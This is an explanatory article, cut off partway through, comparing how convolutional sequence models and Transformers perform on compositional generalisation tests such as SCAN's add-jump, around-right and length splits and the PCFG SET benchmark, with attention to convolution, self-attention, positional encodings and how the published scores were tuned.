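# Why Transformers and convolutional sequence models differ on novel compositions

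## The two architectures and the SCAN test

Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the verb "skip" can act on "skip twice" the first time they hear it. Researchers test neural networks for this ability with novel compositions, which are combinations that do not appear in the training data but whose parts do.

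Both architectures are sequence-to-sequence models, which take in one string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce another, as in translation from English to French. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) introduced ConvS2S, a model built from convolutions, which combine each token only with its near neighbours. Shortly afterwards, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which relates tokens to one another through attention, a learned weighted average over the whole sequence. Most large language models today are Transformers.

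Between 2019 and 2021, several groups compared the two designs on compositional tests. ConvS2S did far better at applying known modifiers to a newly learned verb, but the Transformer equalled or beat it on several other tests. Any explanation has to account for both results, starting from what the tests require and how the two models process a command.

### SCAN

Much of the evidence comes from SCAN, a synthetic task that Lake and Baroni (2018) designed in *Generalization without Systematicity* to isolate composition from the other difficulties of language. Each input is a command in a 13-word subset of English, and the output is a sequence of actions drawn from WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN. Every command has exactly one correct output.

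SCAN translates commands into actions using a few rules. A verb alone gives its action. "Left" or "right" puts a turn before that action, so "walk left" gives LTURN WALK. "Opposite" gives two turns and then the action, while "around" gives four turns with the action after each one. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. "And" joins the actions of two phrases in the order they are written, and "after" joins them in reverse. The verb "turn" has no action besides the turning itself, so "turn around left" gives four LTURNs.

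Three translations show the rules at work:

- "jump thrice" gives JUMP JUMP JUMP. One modifier acts on one verb.
- "jump around right" gives RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP. "Right" fixes the direction of the turn, and "around" fixes how often the turn and the jump alternate.
- "jump opposite left after walk around left" gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. Because of "after", the second half of the command comes first in the output: eight actions for "walk around left", then three for "jump opposite left".

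The grammar has no recursion, so it generates a finite list of commands, most of which recombine a small set of phrases. There are 34 basic phrases: four bare verbs, ten phrases with a direction (such as "turn left" or "run right"), ten with "opposite" and ten with "around". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is one of these, or two of them joined by "and" or "after", which makes 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands. The longest have nine words, for example "jump around left twice and run opposite right thrice".

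The usual score is sequence accuracy, the share of test commands for which the model's whole output is correct, so one missing turn in a sequence of forty actions makes the answer wrong.

### Four ways to divide the commands

SCAN becomes a test of composition through the choice of which commands go into training. Each such division is a "split".

| Split | What training leaves out | A training command | A test command |
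|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of all commands | "jump opposite right after turn opposite right" | "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" |
| Add-jump | "jump" in any combination | "run twice" | "jump twice" |
| Around-right | "around" together with "right" | "jump around left" | "jump around right" |
| Length | every output longer than 22 actions | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right" | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" |

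The random split is a baseline. Its test commands do not appear in training, but both halves of each command do. For the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", Lake and Baroni counted 83 training commands that contain "jump opposite right after" and another 83 that contain "after walk around right thrice". A model can therefore do well by combining long sequences from its training data.

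In the add-jump split, training contains every command without the word "jump", plus the single command "jump" on its own. The grammar yields 13,204 distinct training commands and 7,706 test commands. Lake and Baroni repeated "jump" until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the word is common in training but never appears with other words. Likewise, the action JUMP occurs in training outputs only by itself, never before or after another action. Lake and Baroni also ran a version with "turn left" as the isolated command. The gap there is much smaller because LTURN appears in the outputs of many other commands, such as "walk left".

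Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, added the around-right split to test models without any new words. In training, "around" appears with "left", and "right" appears with everything except "around", so both words are familiar. The model has to work out how "around" applies to "right", a direction it has never modified in training. Loula and colleagues dropped commands containing "turn around right" altogether because "turn" behaves oddly, which leaves 15,225 commands for training and 4,476 for testing.

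In the length split, the training set contains the 16,990 commands with outputs of at most 22 actions, and the test set contains the other 3,920, with outputs of 24 to 48 actions. The two commands in the table differ by one word, but "thrice" lengthens the output from 19 actions to 25. The words and most of the phrases are familiar from training, and the difficulty is producing outputs longer than any in training.

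Researchers still use the add-jump and around-right splits. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) aims to raise accuracy on both, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses add-jump as the worked example in a formal account of when composition succeeds.

### Why add-jump has no forced answer

The training data do not determine what "jump twice" means, though JUMP JUMP seems obvious to a human reader. Under one rule, "twice" doubles the output of whatever verb precedes it. Under another, "twice" doubles the output of "walk", "run", "look" and the turning phrases, but any command that contains "jump" gives JUMP. Both rules give the correct output for all 13,204 training commands and differ only on the test set. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, 2021) makes the same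 point with a five-command version of the task, in which a single JUMP is also consistent with the data as the output for "jump twice".

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, use a quiz question to show that the same data can fit different generalisations: if f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 8 if f doubles its input, 7 if f adds three, 6 if f is constant, and any other number under a suitably contrived function. The example does not determine the answer, so a learner's choice depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it settle on one generalisation over another when the training data fit both.

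Architecture is only one source of inductive bias. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) also count penalties on large weights, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), data augmentation and the optimisation algorithm. They add that a bias can hurt when it imposes a constraint that does not suit the task, so a bias that helps on add-jump may have no effect on around-right, or may make performance worse.

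Lake and Baroni, by contrast, hold that the training data do provide enough evidence, since "twice" appears with many verbs and a learner that extracts the rule "x twice means x, then x" can apply it to any new x. The two descriptions are compatible, because the evidence is sufficient for a learner already disposed to treat verbs as interchangeable, and Lake and Baroni concede that a network may lack any evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The training examples of "around" don't settle the meaning of "around right" either, because "around" occurs only with "left", so a rule on which "around" always means four left turns also fits. But the rest of SCAN, where "left" and "right" behave as mirror images, is evidence against that rule.

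A model that learns the training set perfectly but fails add-jump has fitted the data with a different rule from the one needed to pass the test. The question is then which features of a convolutional model or a Transformer make it more likely to learn one rule or the other.

### What the two models share

ConvS2S and the Transformer are both encoder-decoder models. The encoder replaces each word of the command with an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It outputs one vector for each word, which also contains information about the surrounding words. The decoder writes the output one action at a time. At each step it takes in the actions written so far, forms a weighted average of the encoder's vectors (decoder-to-encoder attention), and computes a probability for every possible next action. For "jump twice", a correct decoder produces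 JUMP, JUMP, and an end-of-sequence marker.

In both models, the decoder can draw on any word of the command at any step. The contrast between "local" and "global" processing refers only to how vectors exchange information within the encoder and within the decoder. This exchange is usually called mixing, and the two models do it quite differently.

### Mixing by convolution

A convolution of kernel width k computes the new vector at a position from the k old vectors centred there. With k = 5, the encoder of ConvS2S computes

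hᵢ (new) = g(W · [hᵢ₋₂, hᵢ₋₁, hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂] + b) + hᵢ

where the square brackets stand for the five vectors laid end to end, W and b are learned weights, and g is a gated linear unit, which scales each component of the result by a learned value between 0 and 1. The final "+ hᵢ" is a residual connection: it carries the old vector forward, so the layer only has to compute a change to it.

Battaglia and colleagues identify two inductive biases in this operation. The first is locality, since nothing outside the window of k vectors can influence the result. The second is reuse of a single rule, since W is the same at every position. A convolution therefore processes "run twice" the same way at the start of a command as in the second half, apart from any difference in the input vectors. W also has a separate block of weights for each place in the window, so a convolution distinguishes the left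 neighbour from the right neighbour without any additional mechanism.

Stacking layers widens the view. One layer covers k positions, and each additional layer extends the stretch by k − 1, because the vectors at the edges of the window already summarise neighbours of their own. After L layers the receptive field, the stretch of input that can influence one vector, is

1 + L(k − 1)

positions. Gehring and colleagues give a case to check this against: six layers with k = 5 cover 25 input elements, and 1 + 6 × 4 = 25.

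With k = 5, each layer extends a vector's view by two words on either side. In the nine-word command "jump around left twice and run opposite right thrice", however, a vector at the end of the command has neighbours on one side only.

| Layers | Words that can influence the vector at word 1 ("jump") | Words that can influence the vector at word 5 ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 3–7 |
| 2 | 1–5 | 1–9 |
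| 3 | 1–7 | 1–9 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 1–9 |

The vector at the first word cannot reflect the last word until layer 4, and vice versa. A vector in the middle combines information from both ends sooner, at layer 2. Published path lengths can therefore look shorter. *Why Self-Attention?* (Tang, Müller and colleagues, 2018) counts the convolutions needed for some vector to depend on both words. For two tokens n places apart, that is n/(k − 1), rounded up, which gives 8/4 = 2 for the two ends of this command.

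In this example, the words that modify each other are close together. "Jump around left" fits inside the first layer's window, "twice" enters the vector for "jump" one layer later, and "thrice", which doesn't modify "jump", enters last. The example doesn't show whether that ordering explains anything about composition.

Depth does not limit ConvS2S on SCAN commands. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, ran it with 6 to 10 layers and kernel widths of 3 to 5. Six layers of width 5 are more than enough for every encoder vector to depend on the entire command. Convolution mainly restricts how early in the network distant words can interact.

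The decoder also uses convolutions, but its window covers only the current position and the k − 1 before it, because actions the decoder has not yet written cannot influence the current step. The formula for the receptive field is the same, so six layers of width 5 cover 25 positions, about half of SCAN's longest output of 48 actions.

### Mixing by self-attention

In a Transformer the vectors of a sequence mix through self-attention, which has no window. From each vector the layer computes three others by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query qᵢ, a key uᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query of token i and the key of token j give a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

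sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · uⱼ) / √d

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum over m runs over every token in the sequence. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The weights for token i are positive and add up to 1, so the output oᵢ is a weighted average of all the values.

Because exp(sᵢⱼ) is never exactly zero, every token contributes to every other token's output in the first layer. In the nine-word command, "jump" and "thrice" interact at layer 1, just as "jump" and "around" do. The attention span, the greatest distance at which one token can attend to another within a layer, is the length of the command. The formula has no term for distance, so any preference for nearby words has to be learned through the queries and keys.

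A convolution selects its weights by the offset between two positions, regardless of the words there, while self-attention computes each weight from the contents of the two positions, not their offset. Vaswani and colleagues note that averaging over so many positions reduces resolution, and they counter this by running several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Their model has eight heads, each with its own matrices, so each can weight the sequence differently.

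A mask in the Transformer's decoder blocks attention to later positions, for the same reason that the convolutional model's decoder looks only backwards. The feed-forward sublayer in each Transformer layer processes each position separately, so in the encoder only attention mixes information between positions.

### Why attention needs a position signal

The attention formula ignores distance, so it also ignores order. In SCAN, "walk after run" means RUN WALK and "run after walk" means WALK RUN. Without information about position, the vector for "walk" gets the same scores against "walk", "after" and "run" in both commands, and the softmax averages the same three values under the same weights. The output vector for "walk" is therefore the same in both commands, as are the other two, and they stay the same through later layers. The decoder then averages over the same three encoder vectors,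 so it must produce the same output for both commands, and that output will be wrong for at least one of them.

Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give a one-line proof that permuting the input of a plain self-attention layer merely permutes its output. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends this by induction to the whole stack of layers and concludes that such a network cannot solve any task where order matters. The result holds for attention without a causal mask, as in the encoder. A causal mask breaks the symmetry because the first token averages over one value, the second over two, and so on. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) studies how masked networks recover position on their own, but an encoder reading a SCAN command has no such mask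 and cannot recover position this way.

The original remedy is an absolute position encoding, a signal that marks each token by its index in the sequence. The model adds a position vector pᵢ to the embedding eᵢ of the word at index i before the first layer. The position vectors can be a table of learned parameters, one row per index, or they can come from a fixed formula. Vaswani and colleagues tried both and chose sine and cosine waves:

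PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)), PE(pos, 2i + 1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

where pos is the index, d is now the length of the embedding, and i picks out a pair of its components. They hoped that this form would carry over to sequences longer than those in training. They also noted that the encoding a fixed number of places further on is a linear function of the encoding at the present place, which might let the model learn to attend by distance.

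Adding the word and position vectors makes the attention score depend on both. In the first layer, the product of (eᵢ + pᵢ) and (eⱼ + pⱼ) expands into four terms: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. A score can therefore come to depend on a particular word being at a particular index.

A relative position encoding represents the distance between each pair of tokens. Dufter and colleagues explain its appeal with the sentences "The cat chased the dog" and "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog", where the extra word shifts every index but doesn't change the distance between "cat" and "dog". The same is true of SCAN commands. "Run" and "twice" have indices 1 and 2 in "run twice" and 3 and 4 in "walk and run twice", but "twice" comes right after "run" in both.

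Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, put the distance directly into the attention score by adding a learned vector to the key:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · (uⱼ + aⱼ₋ᵢ) / √d

The vector a depends only on j − i. Beyond a chosen maximum distance c, all pairs in each direction share the same vector, so the model learns 2c + 1 vectors and has one for every distance, even in sequences longer than any in training. The model also adds a second set of such vectors to the values. Other versions add a single learned number to the score for each distance. In all of them, a pair of neighbouring words receives the same position signal wherever it occurs in the command.

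Like the Transformer, ConvS2S receives absolute positions in its standard form, although its convolutions also register relative order within the kernel. Gehring and colleagues add a learned absolute position embedding to every input token of the encoder and decoder to indicate which part of the sequence the model is processing. The convolutions therefore apply the same rule at every position, but to inputs that vary with position. The learned table also has no useful embedding for positions that training never reached, and Dessì and Baroni attribute their model's trouble with the length split to this.

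Mixing and position are the most visible differences between the two models, but the standard versions also differ in many other ways. ConvS2S has gates, which the original Transformer lacks, and its decoder attention returns the input embeddings along with the encoder's outputs. Chaabouni and colleagues add that the models normalise their vectors differently and are trained with different optimisers, and they point out that any of these differences could in principle affect the inductive bias.

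## Where convolutional models beat Transformers, and where they do not

The evidence that convolutional models compose well starts with Dessì and Baroni (2019), who reported that ConvS2S got 69.2% of test commands right on SCAN's add-jump split and 56.7% on its around-right split. Earlier work on SCAN had mostly used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and carry a memory vector from each word to the next. The standard one, the LSTM (long short-term memory), had scored 1.2% on add-jump and 2.5% on around-right.

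ConvS2S scores 100% on the random split and the LSTM scores 99.8%, so they differ substantially only when training leaves out a whole class of combinations. Even then, the difference can be small. When "turn left" is the isolated command instead of "jump", ConvS2S is nearly perfect, but Lake and Baroni's LSTM also reaches 90.0%. On the length split, ConvS2S scores close to 0%, below the LSTM's 13.8%.

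Size may account for some of the difference, since the LSTM that did best across Lake and Baroni's experiments had about a quarter as many parameters as the best ConvS2S. But Lake and Baroni searched 180 recurrent architectures, and none scored above 1.2% on add-jump. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) later reported 12.5% for a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with attention, which is still far below the ConvS2S score of 69.2%.

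### Mistakes that follow no rule

ConvS2S's 69% score does not seem to come from learning some of SCAN's rules and missing others. Each rule belongs to a single word, so a missing rule would cause more errors on commands containing that word. A model that had learned "twice" but not "thrice", for example, would get "jump twice" right and "jump thrice" wrong. Dessì and Baroni found that their best models had roughly the same error rate on the commands containing each word.

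They also read through the errors and found many pairs of commands that differ in a single verb, where the model got one right and the other wrong:

- On the add-jump split, the model handled "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run".
- On the around-right split, it handled "run around right" correctly but stopped too early on "walk around right".

"Walk" and "run" appear in exactly the same kinds of training command, so no rule of SCAN separates the two commands in either pair.

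A model that had the right rules but applied them unreliably would also make scattered mistakes. If it got each action right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a 20-action output correctly only 67% of the time. But most of its failures would be on long outputs, whereas "jump left after run" needs just three actions. Dessì and Baroni conclude that ConvS2S generalises to a considerable degree without anything like rule-based reasoning.

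Recurrent networks make similar mistakes. The LSTM that Loula and colleagues trained on the around-right split got "jump right after walk around right" correct, but on "walk around right" alone it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn. ConvS2S gets many more new commands correct than the LSTM, but neither has learned the grammar.

### The Transformer on the same splits

Dessì and Baroni left testing Transformers for later work because they found them more cumbersome to train. Two other groups have since published Transformer scores on the same splits. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues compared a wide range of models on SCAN and a larger data set in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020). Chaabouni and colleagues trained a standard Transformer in 2021 as the baseline for their modified versions.

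| SCAN split | LSTM | ConvS2S | Transformer, Furrer and colleagues | Transformer, Chaabouni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8% | 100.0% | not reported | 100.0% |
| "Turn left" isolated | 90.0% | nearly perfect | 99.6% | not reported |
| Add-jump | 1.2% | 69.2% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Around-right | 2.5% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 97.6% |
| Length | 13.8% | about 0% | 0.0% | about 10% |

Add-jump is the only row in which ConvS2S clearly beats the Transformer. Both groups found that the Transformer fails there about as badly as the LSTM. On around-right, Furrer and colleagues' Transformer roughly ties with ConvS2S, while Chaabouni and colleagues' beats ConvS2S by 41 points. Given this gap between the two Transformers, it is unclear how much the results depend on how each group trained and selected its models.

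### Tuning, seeds and spread

The ConvS2S scores come from the best of 2,430 configurations. Dessì and Baroni tried every combination of six batch sizes, three learning rates, three layer widths, five depths, three kernel widths and three dropout rates. They ran each configuration with five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and reported the one with the highest average accuracy on the test set.

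Researchers normally choose a model configuration by its score on a validation set held back from the training data, and look at the test set only afterwards. Dessì and Baroni argue that this doesn't suit SCAN, because the held-back commands resemble the training commands and not the test commands. A validation set for add-jump would contain no combinations with "jump", so almost any well-trained model would get it right.

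The best of the 2,430 configurations probably had lucky seeds as well as good settings, so its score is likely too high. Dessì and Baroni also looked for the configuration that did best across all three of their main splits (random, add-jump and around-right). It scored 60.67% on add-jump and 53.25% on around-right. These are probably better estimates, although this configuration was also chosen using test data.

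Chaabouni and colleagues also chose their Transformer by test accuracy, from 24 possible encoders and 24 possible decoders. They say this shows that at least some configurations can generalise, which is a weaker claim than that a typical one will. Furrer and colleagues instead tuned their models on a random split of CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a data set that pairs English questions with database queries, so SCAN test scores did not influence their settings.

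This difference in tuning may be why the two Transformers score 53.3% and 97.6% on around-right, though neither group tested that. If so, the fairer comparison for ConvS2S is with the Transformer that scores 97.6%, since that score and ConvS2S's both come from a search on the test set. Such a search can't explain the advantage of ConvS2S on add-jump, because a search of the same kind brought the Transformer only to 3.4%.

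ConvS2S is also sensitive to its settings. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained a version with five layers, one fewer than the shallowest in Dessì and Baroni's search, using ten seeds. It reached 14%, 26% or 36% on add-jump, depending on kernel width. The 26% version had the same kernel width as the configuration that scored 60.67% for Dessì and Baroni. All three versions scored above 98% on the random split, so high accuracy on ordinary test commands doesn't predict accuracy on add-jump. The Transformer in the same experiment scored below 1% on add-jump, though it was also slightly weaker on the random split, at 94%. ConvS2S scores higher than the Transformer on add-jump in all these comparisons, but the margin ranges from about 14 points to about 68.

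The published margins of error need some care, because "±" means different things in different papers. Dessì and Baroni give the standard deviation, which describes how much individual runs vary. Chaabouni and colleagues give the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Their results table copies the ConvS2S figures unchanged under a caption that defines "±" as the standard error, so ConvS2S looks less certain there than it is. With the ConvS2S figures converted to standard errors, the comparison is:

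| Model | Seeds | Add-jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 5 | 69.2 ± 3.7 | 56.7 ± 4.6 |
| Transformer, Chaabouni and colleagues | 3 | 3.4 ± 2.0 | 97.6 ± 1.5 |

Both gaps are many times larger than the uncertainty, although three or five runs give only a rough idea of the spread. But the other Transformer ties with ConvS2S on around-right, where their scores of 53.3% and 56.7% have standard deviations of 10.9 and 10.2 points.

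### What a SCAN score measures

Even if ConvS2S is better at add-jump, it may not be better at composition in general. Loula and colleagues argue that add-jump mainly tests how quickly a network learns a useful embedding for a new word. Lake and Baroni had found signs of this inside their LSTM. They compared the encoder's vectors for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65. The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The LSTM had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it had no basis for treating "jump twice" like "run twice".

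The around-right split has no new words, so it avoids this problem. ConvS2S has no advantage over the Transformer there. It leads only in using a newly learned verb, which is a narrower skill than recombining familiar parts.

Bastings and colleagues criticize the SCAN benchmark because its outputs contain few internal dependencies. A decoder can usually work out the next action from the command and a simple count, without knowing its previous actions. For example, it can translate "walk twice and turn left" phrase by phrase. Bastings and colleagues tested this by cutting the connections that feed each output back into the decoder, and the networks still scored 100% on the random split. When "turn left" was the isolated command, cutting the connections raised the accuracy of a gated recurrent unit with attention from 59.1% to 90.8%.

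They then reversed the task, giving the network the actions and asking for a command, and called it NACS. In this task, the correct next word can depend on the words already produced. The sequence WALK JUMP can come from "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", and both count as correct, but a network that begins with "walk" must continue with "and", while one that begins with "jump" must continue with "after". On the random split of NACS, the same cut-down network fell to 51.2%, while the intact one scored 99.8%. A network can therefore score perfectly on SCAN and still do poorly on a task with dependencies in its output.

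Bastings and colleagues suggest that networks good at long-range dependencies may do worse on SCAN because they pick up accidental patterns in the training outputs. This would fit the Transformer's failure on add-jump, but their experiments included only recurrent networks. Cutting the connections also lowered the gated recurrent unit's accuracy on add-jump from 12.5% to 0.7%, so simplicity alone doesn't solve that split.

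A small change in the data matters much more. When Bastings and colleagues added a single combined command with "jump" to the training set, the intact network's accuracy rose from 12.5% to 58.2%, and with 32 such commands it reached 99.6%. The low add-jump score depends heavily on the training set containing no evidence that "jump" behaves like other verbs.

Furrer and colleagues found that the ranking of models on one SCAN split poorly predicts their ranking on another. The clearest case involves two Transformers, their standard one and T5-small, a small version of a Google language model, which they trained from scratch without its usual pre-training on English text. Their comparison includes an "opposite right" split, which works like around-right but withholds the combination of "opposite" and "right".

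| SCAN split | Standard Transformer | T5-small from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Add-jump | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| "Turn left" isolated | 99.6% | 45.7% |
| Around-right | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Opposite-right | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Length | 0.0% | 19.4% |

Furrer and colleagues have no explanation for these differences. If two Transformers can differ this much on around-right, a single score there is weak evidence about Transformers as a class. Two further variants that Furrer and colleagues trained without pre-training scored 0.3% and 0.6% on add-jump, so failure on add-jump is the only result that all four versions share.

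They recommend a different kind of split, maximum compound divergence, which keeps the frequency of each rule similar in training and test while making the combinations of rules as different as possible. Their table has no ConvS2S score on such a split. On the SCAN version, the standard Transformer scored 0.9% and an LSTM with attention scored 6.1%. On the CFQ version, the Transformer did better than the LSTM, scoring 17.8% against 14.9%.

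### PCFG SET, where the order reverses

One benchmark puts ConvS2S and the Transformer through several compositional tests on the same data. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, built PCFG SET, in which each input is a nested instruction for editing strings of characters and the output is the finished string. (PCFG stands for probabilistic context-free grammar, the kind of grammar that generates the inputs.) Six functions take one string:

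- copy leaves the string as it is
- reverse turns it back to front
- shift moves the first character to the end
- swap exchanges the first and last characters
- repeat writes the whole string twice
- echo writes the last character a second time

Four more functions take two strings separated by a comma. The functions append and prepend join the strings in opposite orders, remove_first deletes the first string, and remove_second deletes the second.

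Unlike SCAN's grammar, this one is recursive, so functions can apply to the results of other functions and instructions can nest to any depth. To solve "append swap F G H , repeat I J", a model has to turn F G H into H G F, turn I J into I J I J, and join the two to get H G F I J I J. Hupkes and colleagues generated about 100,000 examples from an alphabet of 520 characters and matched their length and depth to those of English sentences. They never used the same string argument twice, which makes memorising strings a poor strategy.

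They trained an LSTM with attention, ConvS2S and a Transformer three times each and scored them by sequence accuracy.

| PCFG SET test | LSTM | ConvS2S | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The standard deviations are at most 0.03, so lucky seeds don't explain the Transformer's lead. Untuned settings might explain part of it. Hupkes and colleagues took reasonable settings from earlier papers without searching for better ones, and they warn against reading the results as general claims about the three architectures. ConvS2S's add-jump score more than doubled from one configuration to another, so a search might raise its scores here too, though it might also raise the Transformer's.

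Some of the Transformer's advantage on the overall test, which splits the data randomly, comes from particular functions. Reverse is much harder than echo, swap or shift for ConvS2S and the LSTM, but about as easy as those three for the Transformer. Hupkes and colleagues attribute this to architecture, since the Transformer isn't tied to the local order of the input and can read it backwards more easily.

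The systematicity test comes closest to SCAN's around-right split. Hupkes and colleagues held out four pairs of functions: append swap, append remove_second, repeat remove_second and swap repeat. They removed from training every input in which one of these pairs appears side by side, and every test input contains at least one such pair. For example, "append swap F G H , repeat I J" would belong in the test set. The two functions of a pair can still occur in the same training input if they aren't adjacent, so "repeat reverse remove_second A B , C D" is allowed. This left 82,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

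The Transformer beat ConvS2S on all four pairs, but by very different amounts. It scored 0.53 to ConvS2S's 0.49 on swap repeat, and 0.80 to 0.46 on append remove_second. With only four pairs, the choice of pairs could make the average gap look larger or smaller.

All three models did much worse on unseen pairs of functions than on the overall test, even though that test also requires new combinations. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the models may learn common pairs of functions as single units. A model that has seen "repeat copy" many times could apply it in one step without learning "repeat" and "copy" separately, but this would fail on a pair it had never seen.

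The productivity test resembles SCAN's length split. Training inputs contain at most eight functions, while test inputs contain nine to 35. The Transformer got half of the test inputs right and ConvS2S fewer than a third. Few of the errors came from stopping too early, as only 6% of the wrong answers from ConvS2S and 8% of those from the Transformer were incomplete pieces of the right answer.

For any given number of functions, the Transformer does worse after training only on short inputs than after training on the full range. ConvS2S does about equally badly either way, so it struggles with inputs of many functions even when its training includes some. The Transformer scores higher partly because it is better at the task overall.

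The only benchmark test on which ConvS2S beat the Transformer measures how locally a model composes, and the margin was small (0.59 to 0.54).

The Transformer easily beats ConvS2S on another test that closely resembles add-jump. Hupkes and colleagues invented synonyms for four functions, such as swap_syn for swap. In training, a synonym appeared only in inputs with no other function, and only 0.1% of training examples contained one. They then replaced the original functions with their synonyms in complex inputs and checked whether each model's output stayed the same. The Transformer's output stayed the same in 90% of cases, compared with 58% for ConvS2S. Some of the matching outputs could be the same wrong answer, but the gap is similar when counting only cases where both outputs were correct, at 84% to 53%.

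In both tests a model meets a new word in simple inputs and has to use it in complex ones, yet the Transformer does well on one and fails the other. One difference is that swap_syn only rearranges characters the decoder has already written in many combinations, whereas the add-jump training data show JUMP only on its own. The Transformer's weakness may therefore be specific to output symbols it has only produced alone. The "turn left" version of the SCAN test supports this, because LTURN is familiar from other outputs and the standard Transformer scored 99.6%. But the tests also differ in other ways. Training included swap_syn with a variety of strings but "jump" only as one repeated command, and none of these experiments changes one factor while holding the others fixed.

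## The case that local processing helps composition

One explanation for the add-jump gap is that ConvS2S builds up from small groups of adjacent words, whereas the Transformer relates all the words of a command at once. Hupkes and colleagues explain that the first convolutional layer combines a few adjacent words and each later layer combines a few vectors from the layer below, forming larger and larger units. They see this as a built-in bias towards compositional representations. Self-attention relates distant words as easily as neighbouring ones, which should help with long-distance relations, but they suspect it makes consecutive words harder to relate.

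Chaabouni and colleagues also argue that SCAN has only local dependencies, so a layer limited to nearby words loses no information it needs and avoids learning accidental correlations with distant ones. They expect the same restriction to suit natural language, which favours constructions whose words are close together.

Some theory also favors local processing. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, analyses infinitely wide convolutional networks and finds that locality, rather than the reuse of one rule at every position, determines how quickly their error falls as training data grow. The result applies when the target function breaks down into local parts and the test data resemble the training data, so it does not directly cover novel compositions.

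### Near and distant words in a command

The command "jump around right and walk twice" translates to RTURN JUMP four times, then WALK WALK. Some pairs of words in it depend on each other and some do not:

| Pair of words | Distance | Does one affect how to read the other? |
|---|---|---|
| "around", "right" | 1 | Yes: "right" sets the direction of the four turns |
| "jump", "around" | 1 | Yes: a jump follows each turn |
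| "walk", "twice" | 1 | Yes: there are two walks |
| "right", "walk" | 2 | No |
| "jump", "and" | 3 | Only for order: with "after", the jumps would come last |
| "jump", "twice" | 5 | No |

Chaabouni and colleagues are therefore largely right about the input. The longest SCAN phrases have four words, as in "jump around right thrice", so a modifier is never more than three places from its verb. "After" is the main exception, and Bastings and colleagues note that it is the only rule that requires global reordering. Dependencies in the output are longer. The decoder has to keep track of eight actions to stop after the fourth RTURN JUMP and switch to WALK, and the output of a single phrase can be up to 24 actions long.

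Closeness is also an imperfect guide to which words belong together. In "jump around right and walk", "right" is two places from both "jump" and "walk" but modifies only "jump". A window of width 3 centred on "around" covers exactly "jump around right", but one centred on "and" covers "right and walk", which mixes the two halves of the command.

It is harder to say which accidental correlations a short reach would prevent on add-jump. The training set contains every command without "jump", so each of the 81 phrases without "jump" appears with all the others, in both orders and with both conjunctions. The words in one half of a command therefore carry no information about the actions in the other half. The one misleading regularity is that "jump" always appears alone. A short reach does not protect against that, because the two words in "jump twice" are adjacent and a convolution of width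 3 combines them in its first layer, just as self-attention does.

A different version of the argument seems more plausible for this split. During training, the model never combines the vector for "jump" with another word's vector. In a test command, the Transformer's first layer mixes this unfamiliar vector into every other word, whereas a convolution of width 3 mixes it only into the immediate neighbours. The representations of words far from "jump" would therefore stay the same as in training for at least a few layers. This is conjecture, because none of the SCAN experiments isolates the effect.

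### What happens when the kernel gets wider

If a short reach helps composition, narrow kernels should beat wide ones. Chaabouni and colleagues credit the locality hypothesis partly to Dessì and Baroni, who conjectured something close to the opposite. They thought wide kernels would make the network more compositional by pushing it to take in more context and learn templates spanning several words.

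To test the idea, they started from the configuration that did best across their three splits, which has six layers of width 5, and varied the encoder and decoder widths separately from 1 to 5. A convolution of width 1 does not combine information from neighbouring positions, so an encoder of width 1 gives each word a vector that contains no information about its neighbours. A decoder of width 1 has only the latest action, its position in the output, and whatever attention retrieves from the command.

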